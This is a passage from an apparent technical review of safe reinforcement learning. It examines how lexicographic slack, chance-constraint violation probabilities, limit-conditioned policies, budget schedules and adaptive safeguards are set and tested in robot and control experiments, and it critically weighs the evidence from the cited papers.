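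That result supports using limits rather than fixed weights, but it provides little evidence about the value of the ordering. Tercan and Prabhu point out that if a policy can satisfy all the constraints, their order doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and the car could satisfy both limits whichever came first. A harder test would make the costs conflict, for example by requiring the car to exceed the speed limit to avoid a crash. Tightening the limits until they became incompatible would also show whether the method protects the higher priority, and how sharply behaviour changes at that point.

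Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, apply priorities to a robot policy that somebody else has trained. In simulation, a delivery robot has to reach front doors while avoiding kerbs it can't climb and, where possible, lawns. At each planning step, the trained policy proposes 16 paths. The method adjusts each one to reduce lawn driving without making the path harder to traverse. It then keeps the paths within 0.1 of the lowest traversability cost, then those within 0.05 of the lowest lawn cost, then those within 1.5 metres of the best progress towards the goal. A value estimate from the original policy breaks any remaining tie.

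Jia and How say they use tolerances because the costs are noisy, and without a tolerance a meaningless difference could decide which path the robot takes. They don't explain the particular values or test others, although they did tune the method as a whole on seven episodes. Only the 1.5-metre tolerance has an obvious meaning. The 0.1 tolerance applies to a risk score that combines the worst readings around the robot and discounts those further along the path, so it is hard to say how much danger it permits. The 10-centimetre height at which a step counts as high risk has a better basis, because it is a conservative limit drawn from step-climbing tests.

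The tolerance is also relative to the best of the 16 proposals, so at least one path always passes. This keeps the robot moving, but the filter can't reject all 16 when they are all dangerous. A designer would need a separate absolute limit for that.

Jia and How tested the filter alone as well as the full method, with three repeats of 60 episodes:

| Method | Successful episodes | Metres on lawn per episode | Episodes failed at a step |
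|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 12.0 |
| Filter only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 9.0 |
| Adjustment and filter | 56.0 | 2.60 | 2.0 |

The filter's effect on lawn driving is much larger than the variation between repeats, but its effect on success isn't, because the original policy's successes varied by about five episodes. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the paths, so badly chosen tolerances probably wouldn't account for most of the result. To stay off the grass, the robot drives about 10 metres further per episode with the full method than with the original policy.

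They did sweep a different setting, the barrier constant, which sets how quickly each adjustment must reduce the higher-priority cost. In a task where a robot arm passes between obstacles, every constant they tried from 0.1 to 1,000 gave 100% success, while smaller ones gave 75% to 77.5%. When they used a fixed weight on the higher-priority cost instead, only a weight of 1 gave 100%. Weights of 10 and above gave 90%, and weights of 0.01 and below gave 35% to 45%. The barrier constant is easy to set because raising it beyond what the task needs has no further effect. Each increase in slack, however, can admit less safe actions, so the sweep is not evidence that the filter's tolerances are as easy to set.

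### How the evidence compares with that on cost limits

The evidence on slack is much weaker than that on cost limits. The CartSafe sweep covers six slack values on one task where safety and reward hardly conflict. Spoor and colleagues reported return and cost for each method and limit on eight tasks, so a reader can work out how much return falls when the limit is tightened. A statement that slack has a gradual effect doesn't allow the same calculation. The maze results are solid because they follow from algebra, but they show only that a uniform slack sometimes fails, not how often it fails on robot tasks.

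Some of the evidence on cost limits also applies to slack on the whole policy, because that slack is effectively a cost limit. If the robot in Spoor and colleagues' goal-driving task can achieve almost zero cost by staying still, then reducing a whole-policy slack from 25 to 10 should have about the same effect as tightening the cost limit, which eliminated most of the return. A lexicographic algorithm might train better or worse than theirs, but the slack should still matter a great deal on that task.

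The same inference doesn't work for slack per decision. At γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.25 per decision permits a total discounted loss of up to 25, but the trained agent might lose all of that or almost none, depending on how often a less safe action helps the lower objective. To find out, an experimenter would have to train agents at several slacks on a task where the objectives conflict and compare each agent's loss of safety with the bound. Until someone does this for the task at hand, a designer who sets a per-decision slack should judge the finished policy by its measured cost.

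## Experiments that vary the permitted violation probability

A designer can check whether a system stays within its permitted violation probability by counting violations. At δ = 0.05 per episode, no more than about 50 of 1,000 test episodes should contain a violation. Experiments that vary δ can show whether the system meets each requested limit and how much performance falls as the limit gets stricter. Several of these experiments test planners that compute a movement from a model of the task instead of learning by trial and error, but learning agents face many of the same difficulties.

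### Requested and obtained rates

Shirai, Jha and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Chance-Constrained Optimization in Contact-Rich Systems for Robust Manipulation*. They planned movements for three simulated systems: a cart balancing a pole between two soft walls, a box sliding on a surface with friction, and two robot arms pushing a box. Each plan covered 20 time steps, about two-thirds of a second, and the system followed it without correcting for errors. For each value of δ, they ran the plan 1,000 times with random disturbances and counted the runs that broke a constraint.

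| System | Requested δ | Obtained rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.2 | 0.147 |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Cart and pole | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Sliding box | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| Sliding box | 0.1 | 0.051 |
| Sliding box | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| Sliding box | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Two arms | 0.5 | 0.419 |
| Two arms | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| Two arms | 0.3 | 0.257 |
| Two arms | 0.2 | 0.217 |

The obtained rate was at or below the requested level in eight of the eleven cases. The excess for the two arms may be chance, since a plan with a true rate of exactly 0.2 would produce 217 or more violations about one time in ten. The excesses for the sliding box are real. At δ = 0.002, 1,000 runs should have produced about two violations but produced ten, which would happen by chance less than one time in 10,000. The obtained rate for the box also responded weakly to the setting, falling by a factor of 8 while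 the requested level fell by a factor of 250.

The rates are mostly low because the planner divides δ among the constraints and time steps with the union bound, which overestimates the total risk when violations cluster. The planner also gives every step an equal share, so the shares for steps where the box is far from any limit go unused.

At the strictest levels, other errors outweigh this caution. The test disturbances came from the same distribution that the planner assumed, so wrong noise settings can't explain the excess violations. Shirai and colleagues blame two approximations. The planner assumes that the possible positions follow a normal distribution, but friction can allow several different contact forces in the same situation, so some runs end up far from the predicted positions. The planner also relaxes the rule that two surfaces either touch or exert no force on each other,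 so the simulated movement differs slightly from the plan even without disturbances. If errors like these cause violations in 1% of runs, they would go unnoticed at δ = 0.1 but would be five times the permitted rate at δ = 0.002.

The planner has to keep the predicted gap between touching surfaces inside a narrow band, with a safety margin on each side. A more exact contact rule narrows the band, and if δ is too small for the band's width, the margins overlap and no plan exists. Widening the band makes the problem solvable again but takes the plan further from real contact. Shirai and colleagues kept the disturbances small partly for this reason.

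### When the model is wrong

Much larger gaps appear when a planner leaves out a source of uncertainty. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) tested four planners on a simulated car that has to park between two others. The positions of all three cars are uncertain. Every planner had a permitted collision probability of 0.2 for the ten-second manoeuvre.

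| Planner | What it treats as uncertain | Collision rate in 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| SCORA | Both | 15.5% |
| ε-opt | Parked cars' positions | 22.8% |
| p-Chekov, extended | Both | 59.1% |
| p-Chekov | The car's own position | 93.0% |

The original p-Chekov assumes that the parked cars' positions are known exactly. The extended version accounts for the right sources of uncertainty but estimates the risk from very few sample points, which Dawson and colleagues think is why it performs so badly. Both versions' risk estimates satisfied the constraint. The comparison may favor SCORA, because Dawson and colleagues developed both SCORA and the extension to p-Chekov. Even so, a planner that collides in 59% of attempts when its estimated risk is at most 20% has clearly failed.

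The simulations also checked for collisions at 100 points along each path, while the planners constrained only 16, so a path could be safe at all 16 and still clip a corner between two of them.

In these tests the simulator's noise matched what SCORA assumed. On a real robot, engineers have to estimate the noise, and the same mistake matters more at a small δ. Suppose an engineer sets a margin for normally distributed errors, and the real errors turn out to be 25% larger than expected. The true violation rate becomes:

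| Requested δ | Margin, in expected standard deviations | True rate | True rate divided by δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.031 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |

A cautious assumption about noise instead lowers the violation rate. The margin in Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing problem has to work for any noise whose extremes are no more likely than a normal distribution's. If the noise really is normal, the margin for δ = 0.01 allows violations in only about 0.12% of rounds. In their simulations, the algorithm had a violation rate of 0.02% at each of ten cost thresholds, while a version that limited only the expected cost had rates between 13% and 24%.

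### Adjusting the margin until the measured rate fits

A designer who distrusts the formula can measure the violation rate and adjust the margin until the rate is acceptable. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a pigment. A learned policy controls the light and the nitrate supply. It has to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass each below its own limit throughout a batch.

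Their method first trains a policy with no margin and simulates 1,000 batches. The spread of the results gives an initial margin for each constraint at each time. The method then multiplies these margins by a factor m for each constraint, retrains the policy and simulates again, looking for the m that solves

$$F_{\text{low}}(m)-(1-\delta)=0,$$

where $F_{\text{low}}(m)$ is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a whole batch stays within the limits. This is root-finding, but each evaluation requires training a policy. To save evaluations, the method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next m. It also starts each round of training from the previous policy. The search took no more than 13 rounds.

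| Model of the reactor | Safe batches requested | Obtained without margins | Obtained with margins | Pigment without margins | Pigment with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Learned from eight batches | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The method is designed so that the measured rate of safe batches exceeds the target, because it sets the lower confidence bound on that rate equal to the target. To have 99% confidence that at least 99% of batches are safe, only two or three of the 1,000 simulated batches may fail, so the measured rate rounds to 100%. More simulations would allow a measured rate closer to the target.

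Choosing among 13 policies by their bounds weakens the stated confidence somewhat. Each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 13%. Testing the chosen policy on new batches would restore the 99% confidence. However, new simulations can't correct an error in the model, and a model learned from eight batches may differ a good deal from the reactor.

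### What a stricter level costs

The evidence on performance comes mostly from plots and from comparisons between methods at a fixed permitted violation probability δ. Spoor and colleagues mapped return–cost frontiers for cost limits, but there is no equivalent for δ.

For normally distributed errors, theory predicts that the margin grows slowly as the permitted violation probability δ shrinks. In Shirai and colleagues' sliding-box task, each limit on the box's position gets one-fortieth of δ. The margin is 2.2 standard deviations at δ = 0.5 and 3.9 at δ = 0.002, so making δ 250 times smaller widens the margin by only about 74%. In their plots, the box stays further from the limit and the control effort rises as δ falls. If a gap is barely wide enough, however, a small increase in the margin can close it and force the robot onto a completely different route.

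In the bioreactor, margins reduced the pigment by 2% when the target was 99% and the equations were known, but by 11% when the target was a looser 95% and the model came from data. The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that uncertainty about the system can matter more than whether the permitted violation probability is 0.05 or 0.01.

Overcautious methods sacrifice performance for more safety than the designer requested. Dawson and colleagues also planned movements for a mobile robot arm at δ = 0.05. SCORA's plan had a collision rate of 0.7%, while ε-opt's had a rate of 5.1%, almost exactly the permitted level. The cost of a plan increases with the distance moved in each step, and it was 2.21 for SCORA and 1.97 for ε-opt. Dawson and colleagues describe this as a 0.12% increase, but their figures give 12%. The lower collision rate may well justify the higher cost, but a designer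 who was content with 5% would not have chosen SCORA's plan.

Peng and colleagues trained car-following policies at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, with five runs for each method. They compared three ways of setting the weight on safety:

- A penalty proportional to the current shortfall in safety did not reach the required level with a coefficient of 12. The penalty fades as the shortfall does, so training settles slightly short of the target. A coefficient of 80 made training oscillate, especially at δ = 0.1.
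- The ordinary Lagrange multiplier removed the lasting error but oscillated at δ = 0.1.
- Their own method, the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian, combines the two. It met both levels without the regular oscillations, and had the highest return of the methods that met them.

Peng and colleagues then chose five starting policies with a safety probability below 0.5 and trained them at δ = 0.001. Without the part of the method that restrains the multiplier when safety falls far short of the target, the policies soon became 100% safe but earned little reward for a long time afterwards. Their violation rate was below the permitted level, so a report that omitted the return would make this look like a success. The paper plots returns for both levels in order to compare methods, so the plots show little about how much return is lost at the stricter level.

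### Why small levels are hard to verify

If a policy has a violation probability p per episode, the chance of n independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on p after n clean episodes is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula that Petsagkourakis and colleagues use gives the same bound when there are no violations and the confidence level is 95%.

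| δ to verify | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 30 |
| 0.05 | about 60 |
| 0.01 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 |

Twenty test episodes without a violation show that the violation probability is below about 14%. Verifying δ = 0.001 for a delivery robot would take 3,000 ten-minute trips, or 500 hours of driving, without a violation. One violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trips, so the robot would need about 4,700 trips in total. Any retraining produces a new policy, so the count has to start again. The trips also have to be independent and resemble the ones the robot will make in use, so 3,000 trips across the same empty yard are little evidence about a crowded one.

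A policy that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If the requirement is δ = 0.01 and the true rate is 0.005, the chance of 300 clean episodes is about 22%. To give this policy a 90% chance of passing, the designer would need about 2,600 episodes and would have to accept up to 17 violations. The number of episodes needed to distinguish the true rate from δ roughly quadruples each time the gap between them halves.

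### Policies that remain unresolved

A learning method can account for this uncertainty by returning only policies it can verify. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, September 2026) presents such a method. Its constraint is that the discounted total cost may exceed a budget with probability at most δ.

The method keeps track of how much of the budget remains at each step. It rounds costs up and the budget down, so that rounding errors are always on the safe side. The violation probability from one step is then an average of the violation probabilities from the possible next steps. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities of those next steps, so it uses the worst ones that are consistent with its data:

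$$\bar q(s,b,h)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q(s',b',h+1).$$

Here $\bar q(s,b,h)$ is an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget from state s at step h with budget b left. $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ is the set of plausible next-state probabilities after action a, and b′ is the remaining budget after that action. Working backwards from the last step gives a bound for the whole policy, which Lu and Yi call a certificate. The method considers only policies whose bound is below δ by at least a small margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

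The bounds computed from one data set are valid for every policy at once, so the method can search many policies and pick the best without the selection problem that affects the bioreactor search.

Lu and Yi tested this on a small artificial task with eight decisions, each between a safe and a risky action, at δ = 0.13. With 500 or 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the method never returned a policy. With 2,000, it returned a policy in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always did. Every policy it returned met the constraint. With 8 million, the average return was within 0.1% of the best possible.

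They also tried enforcing δ indirectly, through a limit on expected cost strict enough to guarantee it. Even with 8 million samples, the return on the same task was 11% lower. On a second task, controlling a battery in a power network at δ = 0.15, the return was only 0.2% lower. The return lost by replacing a chance constraint with a conservative cost limit therefore depends heavily on the task.

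A second method in the same paper trains a policy on simulated episodes and then tests it on new ones. In the artificial task, the selected policy had a violation rate of about 0.126, close to the permitted 0.13. The method accepted the policy after a test of 602,267 episodes gave an upper bound of 0.1279. The number of episodes comes from a general formula that doesn't account for how rare violations are. A bound that used the measured rate would have needed roughly 100,000 episodes for the same precision. The difference is much larger when the permitted probability is small. At δ = 0.001, the general formula requires about 1.8 million episodes even if none contains a violation, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule.

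A result can be "unresolved" even when safe policies exist. In the trials with 500 samples, some policies met the constraint, but the data weren't sufficient to confirm it. The designer can then collect more data, choose a more cautious policy or raise δ until a policy passes. Raising δ would make the amount of harm permitted depend on the size of the data set.

### Do common levels reflect what researchers can test?

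Papers often set the permitted violation probability δ to 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. A designer can verify any of these levels with 300 or fewer violation-free episodes, so researchers may have settled on them because they could test them. The table compares the strictest level in each of five papers with the smallest level that the paper's episodes could verify if none contained a violation.

| Source | Strictest δ | Episodes per estimate | Smallest verifiable δ (3/n) |
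|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Shirai and colleagues | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.001 | 4,096 | 0.0007 |
| Lu and Yi | 0.13 | 602,267 | 0.000005 |

Only Shirai and colleagues requested a level too strict to verify with their number of runs, and the measured rate was high enough to show that the plan had failed anyway. The other levels fit the idea that researchers choose levels they can test, but five papers are too few to establish it. Lu and Yi ran enough episodes to test a level about 26,000 times stricter, so the limits of testing can't explain their choice of 0.13. In a fast simulator, a few thousand more episodes take little time. The popularity of 0.05 and 0.01 may be a habit from statistics, where they are the usual significance levels.

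Dawson and colleagues explain why they permitted a violation probability of 0.2 for parking. The two p-Chekov planners, the weakest algorithms in the comparison, failed to find a solution at smaller values, although SCORA succeeded.

Training may limit how small δ can be more than the final test does. A method that adjusts a multiplier needs a new estimate of the violation rate at every update. Peng and colleagues simulate 4,096 stretches of driving per update, so a policy at δ = 0.001 produces about four violations each time, give or take two. With only 100 episodes per update at this δ, about 90% of updates would contain no violations, and the multiplier would fall each time as if the policy were safe. At δ = 0.1, 100 episodes would contain about ten violations, enough for a rough estimate. If this affects how researchers choose δ, those with small training batches would tend to use larger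 values. A survey of published settings could check this.

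## Experiments with policies that take the limit as an input or adjust it

Most methods require training a new agent to try a different limit. A limit-conditioned policy takes the limit as an input, so a user can change the limit after training. Other methods let the limit, or the weight on safety, change during training or operation. In both cases, the designer has to specify something else instead of fixing one number beforehand.

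### Training across a range of limits

The simplest way to condition a policy on the limit is to add the limit to the agent's observations. Yao, Liu and colleagues found in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this works poorly when training covers only a few limits. Their method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), can also learn to behave at limits for which it has collected no data.

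CCPO first splits each value estimate into two parts:

$$Q(s,a\mid d)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(d).$$

Here ψ(s,a) is a list of features of taking action a in state s, and z(d) is a list of weights that depends only on the limit d. If z changes smoothly, an agent with data at limits of 20 and 40 can estimate values at 30. CCPO learns one such estimate for return, $Q_R$, and one for cost, $Q_C$.

For each of many limits, it then works out how the current policy π should change:

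$$q_d(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a\mid d)-\lambda_d\,Q_C(s,a\mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

For each cost limit $d$, CCPO computes a target action distribution $q_d$, which makes an action more likely if its estimated return is high compared with its estimated cost times a multiplier $\lambda_d$. CCPO solves a small optimisation problem to find the $\lambda_d$ that keeps expected cost within $d$, and an $\eta_d$ that stops the policy from changing too much in one update. A single network then learns to reproduce $q_d$ at every limit. CCPO can therefore compute a multiplier for each limit within one training run, while an ordinary Lagrangian method needs a separate run for each limit.

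Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. The simulated robots had to run between two boundaries or circle inside a safe area. The table gives the average excess cost at the limits without training data, counting an episode that stays within its limit as zero. The blend is a weighted combination of two policies, each trained for a single limit with TRPO and a multiplier.

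| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the observation (SAC) | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on every task except running with the ant, where the blend almost never exceeded the limit but had 8% lower return. On the other four tasks, training the blend at six limits instead of three reduced its average excess only from 16.7 to 12.5.

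Six of the ten new limits lie between 20 and 60, and four lie outside that range. The averages cover all ten, so they don't show how well the policy keeps to a limit of 10, the strictest and probably the most important. An excess of 3.25 would be about a third of that limit but only about 5% of a limit of 70. Yao and colleagues' theoretical bound on the excess doesn't apply to a limit of 10 either, because it covers only limits inside the interval the training limits come from.

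### Asking for a cost and a return

The constrained decision transformer learns from recorded episodes, so the agent doesn't have to act unsafely to learn. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from two targets, the return still to collect and the cost still allowed. During training, the targets are the return and cost that the recorded episode accumulated from that point on. After training, a user might ask for a return of 80 at a cost of 10. If the agent then incurs a cost of 4, the cost target drops to 6.

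A user may request a combination of return and cost that the policy can't achieve. Suppose the best recorded episode with a cost of 10 or less has a return of 60, and the user asks for a return of 80 within the same cost limit. The policy has to miss one target, and plain imitation doesn't teach it to miss the return target rather than exceed the cost limit. Liu and colleagues therefore add copies of the best safe episode to the training data, labelled with the impossible request, so that the network learns to respond with the best safe behaviour on record. With a cost limit of 10, this reduced the average cost over five tasks from 15.4 to 7.2. Return fell from 85 to 83 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded return.

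When Liu and colleagues varied the cost target within the range of the recorded data, the actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it. For targets above the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler imitation method did worse on those targets, as its cost rose sharply on one task and its return fell on the others. Levelling off is the right response, but a target above the highest recorded cost is a much easier test than one below the lowest, because the policy can meet the looser target without changing its behaviour.

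Low recorded costs can also be due to luck. Suppose the delivery robot has records of many trips on all three routes, and the user asks for a return of 20 at zero cost. Nine in ten trips on route C match that request, and no trip on route A or B does. A policy that imitates the matching trips will always take route C, even though its average cost is 3. Liu and colleagues warn about lucky episodes and filter out rare ones, but the lucky trips on route C are common.

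Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when this kind of request is reliable. In an idealised case with unlimited data, they bound the gap between the requested totals and the expected ones by

$$C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, α is the smallest share of recorded episodes that match the request, and C is a constant. If one episode in 1,000 matches, the bound is about 84 times as large as if one in ten does. If none match, there is no bound. It is also of little use for the delivery robot, because trips on route C depart from their usual outcome too often.

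RCDT gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, and favours actions with high estimated return. It also penalises estimated cost, and updates the penalty multiplier in the usual way but with a reference cost κ in place of the limit. On three running and swimming tasks, the penalty lowered cost without lowering return.

Bai and colleagues used RCDT to train one policy for each of 34 tasks and tested it at three limits, either 20, 40 and 80 or 10, 20 and 40. They divided the cost at each limit by that limit and averaged the three ratios. RCDT's average was at most 1 on 29 tasks, compared with 23 for the original constrained decision transformer. Using one policy for several limits didn't reduce return in this comparison, as RCDT had a higher average return in all three groups of tasks than TraC, which uses a separate policy for each limit.

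The averaging makes these results weak evidence that the policy obeys each limit. A policy with a cost of 34 at every limit would score 1.7 at 20, 0.85 at 40 and 0.43 at 80. The average is 0.99, so the policy would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Separate results for each limit would show whether the policy obeys all of them.

RCDT's performance also depends heavily on its training data. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of episodes with the highest returns from the hopping robot's data, the policy's normalised return fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its average cost rose from 45% to 74% of the limit, which still counted as safe.

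### Training with changing budgets

An agent may also have to stay within a budget on a task it has never seen. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies a network whose weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new task only through its input, which includes a record of what has happened so far. The tasks include navigating a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, and running under a hidden speed limit.

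The network learns by imitating a teacher program that explores more when more of its cost budget remains. Kwon and colleagues recorded two sets of the teacher's episodes. In one set, the starting budget varied from 1 to 15 on the grid, 10 to 50 in two navigation tasks, and 0 to 15 in two running tasks. In the other, every episode started with the largest budget in that task's range.

On the grid, training with varied budgets raised the final return from 0.73 to 0.89 and cut the share of episodes over budget from 31% to 23%. In the navigation tasks, the success rate nearly doubled, but average cost also rose. Return and cost both improved on only two of the five tasks, the grid and one of the running tasks.

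The test budgets came from the same range as the varied training budgets, so the results don't cover budgets outside it. The network trained only with the largest starting budget was also tested with smaller ones. Kwon and colleagues note this mismatch, which makes it hard to say how much varying the training budget helped. But the results do suggest that a policy trained at one limit may adapt poorly to stricter ones, even with the remaining budget as an input.

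### Adjusting the weight on cost during operation

Kwon and colleagues also add a correction, A-Lag, that works while the agent is in use. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}$. After each episode, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\text{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\,\frac{G-B}{B_{\max}},\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\right),$$

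where G is the cost of the episode, B is the budget and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the range. Clipping keeps λ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. An episode over budget makes the next one more cautious. The first episode has no such protection, because λ starts at zero.

Adjusting λ reduced the share of episodes over budget on all five tasks, by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points, compared with the same network with λ held at zero. It did better on three tasks, equally well on one and worse on one than a fixed multiplier chosen on the training tasks. So most of the benefit may come from having a suitable penalty, and only a little from adjusting it.

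When the ant ran under a hidden speed limit, the share of episodes over budget fell from 21% to 18%, but the average overshoot in those episodes rose from about 7 to 12. The overall result is an improvement only if the size of an overshoot doesn't matter.

### Raising the budget on a schedule

An agent is least predictable early in training, which is a reason to start with a strict limit and loosen it later. *Simmering*, a method from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), does this. In one experiment, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. If the increases come every m updates, the budget at update k is

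$$d_k=\min\bigl(25,\ 10+5\lfloor k/m\rfloor\bigr).$$

This runs in the opposite direction to the decaying slack in lexicographic learning.

The paper has two versions of the method. PI simmering works better when a designer can supply a reasonable schedule. Q simmering needs less prior knowledge because it uses Q-learning to adjust the budget. The paper also adds safety information to the agent's state, and scheduling helped most when combined with this addition.

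In the experiment with budgets from 10 to 25, the PID Lagrangian method earned clearly more return than the other baselines and produced safe policies both with and without simmering, so the comparison is weak evidence for simmering itself. The tests of both versions also used environments with fairly simple states and actions. An agent that learns slowly might make no progress under a strict starting budget, as happened to the four-legged robot in Safety Gym with a limit of 25.

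### Relaxing a limit at a stated price

Resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues developed, lets training loosen the limit itself but charges for doing so. The designer supplies an original limit d and a relaxation cost h(u), which is the price of loosening that limit by u. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\ u\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d+u.$$

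Training can solve this by adjusting the multiplier and the relaxation together:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d-u)\bigr),\qquad u\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ u+\eta\,(\lambda-h'(u))\bigr).$$

The limit loosens while λ, the return gained by loosening it slightly, is greater than the price h′(u), and stops when they are equal.

Suppose the delivery robot can randomise between routes and starts with a limit of 0.2, which only route A meets. Loosening the limit gains 5 units of return per unsafe step up to a limit of 1, then 3 per step up to a limit of 3. With h(u) = ku², the first bit of relaxation is almost free and each further bit costs more. The result depends on k:

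| k | Final limit | Average return | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.825 | 13.1 | Mostly B, sometimes A |
| 2 | 1.0 | 14.0 | B |
| 1 | 1.7 | 16.1 | B on 65% of trips, C on 35% |

Reducing k from 4 to 1 doubles the number of unsafe steps. If h is linear, such as h(u) = 4u, the robot takes route B whether the original limit is 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The method is then equivalent to a fixed penalty on each unsafe step.

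The approach does help when the original limit is impossible to meet. No route meets a limit of 0.1, so an ordinary multiplier would keep rising throughout training. If the limit can loosen, training settles on the route or mixture that best balances reward against loosening the limit.

### Safeguards that respond to the current risk

Adaptive chance-constrained safeguards (ACS) change how much risk the next action may add. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, train one network to estimate V(x), the risk of a future violation from state x, and another to estimate A(x,u), the change in that risk if the robot takes action u. An action is acceptable if

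$$A(x,u)\le F\bigl(\alpha-V(x)\bigr),$$

where α is the tolerated risk and F is a concave function with F(q) ≤ q. Take the simplest case, F(q) = q, with α = 0.2. If the current risk is 0.05, the next action may raise it by up to 0.15. If the current risk is 0.3, the next action has to lower it by at least 0.1.

The method is hierarchical because it works in two stages. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier first proposes an action, and the second stage then corrects that action in small steps until it meets the condition.

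Chen and colleagues treat V as the probability of a violation, but their derivation discounts later violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 161 steps ahead contributes just under 0.2 to V, which is within the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore doesn't limit the chance of ever violating the constraint to 20%.

In simulation, one task was to reach for a button past a cylinder that stood in for a person. ACS had the highest average return and a cost rate of 0.003, compared with 0.05 for the safest competitor, USL. When a robot arm had to pick fruit near a moving cylinder, ACS again had the lowest cost rate, at 0.007 compared with 0.08 for USL, but its average return was lower, at −306 compared with −171 for USL.

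Chen and colleagues also ran 50 episodes on each of two physical robots:

| Method | Arm, success | Arm, collisions per episode | Humanoid, success | Humanoid, collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| CSC | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| USL | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| ACS | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

ACS clearly had the fewest collisions. Chen and colleagues also report a 30% higher success rate, which matches its average relative gain over CSC. ACS succeeded slightly more often than USL on one robot and slightly less often on the other, and PPO succeeded most often on both.

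They varied α on the simulated button task:

| α | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −222 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | −178 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | −138 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | −196 | 0.0028 |

Tightening α from 1 to 0.2 improved both safety and return, so the safeguard must have helped the agent learn or act better. Tightening α further, to 0.05, lowered the return and hardly changed the cost rate.

### What the designer still has to choose

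Every one of these schemes leaves at least one number to choose:

| Scheme | Remaining choice | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| CCPO | Training limits, and the limit in use | The theory assumes evenly spaced training limits |
| RCDT | Reference cost κ, and the limit in use | κ is a tuned setting, 10 in all experiments |
| A-Lag | Range of budgets, cap on λ, and the budget in use | The cap comes from a rule about return |
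| Simmering | Starting budget, increases and final budget | The paper calls its schedule naive |
| Resilient constrained learning | Original limit and relaxation cost | A judgement by the designer |
| ACS | Tolerated risk α | Best result on one simulated task |

ACS adapts its allowance for each action but still relies on a preset α, which stays at 0.2 in the main experiments on every simulated task and both robots. The sweep supports choosing 0.2 over 0.05 for the button task, but it doesn't justify accepting the same risk when a different robot works near a person.

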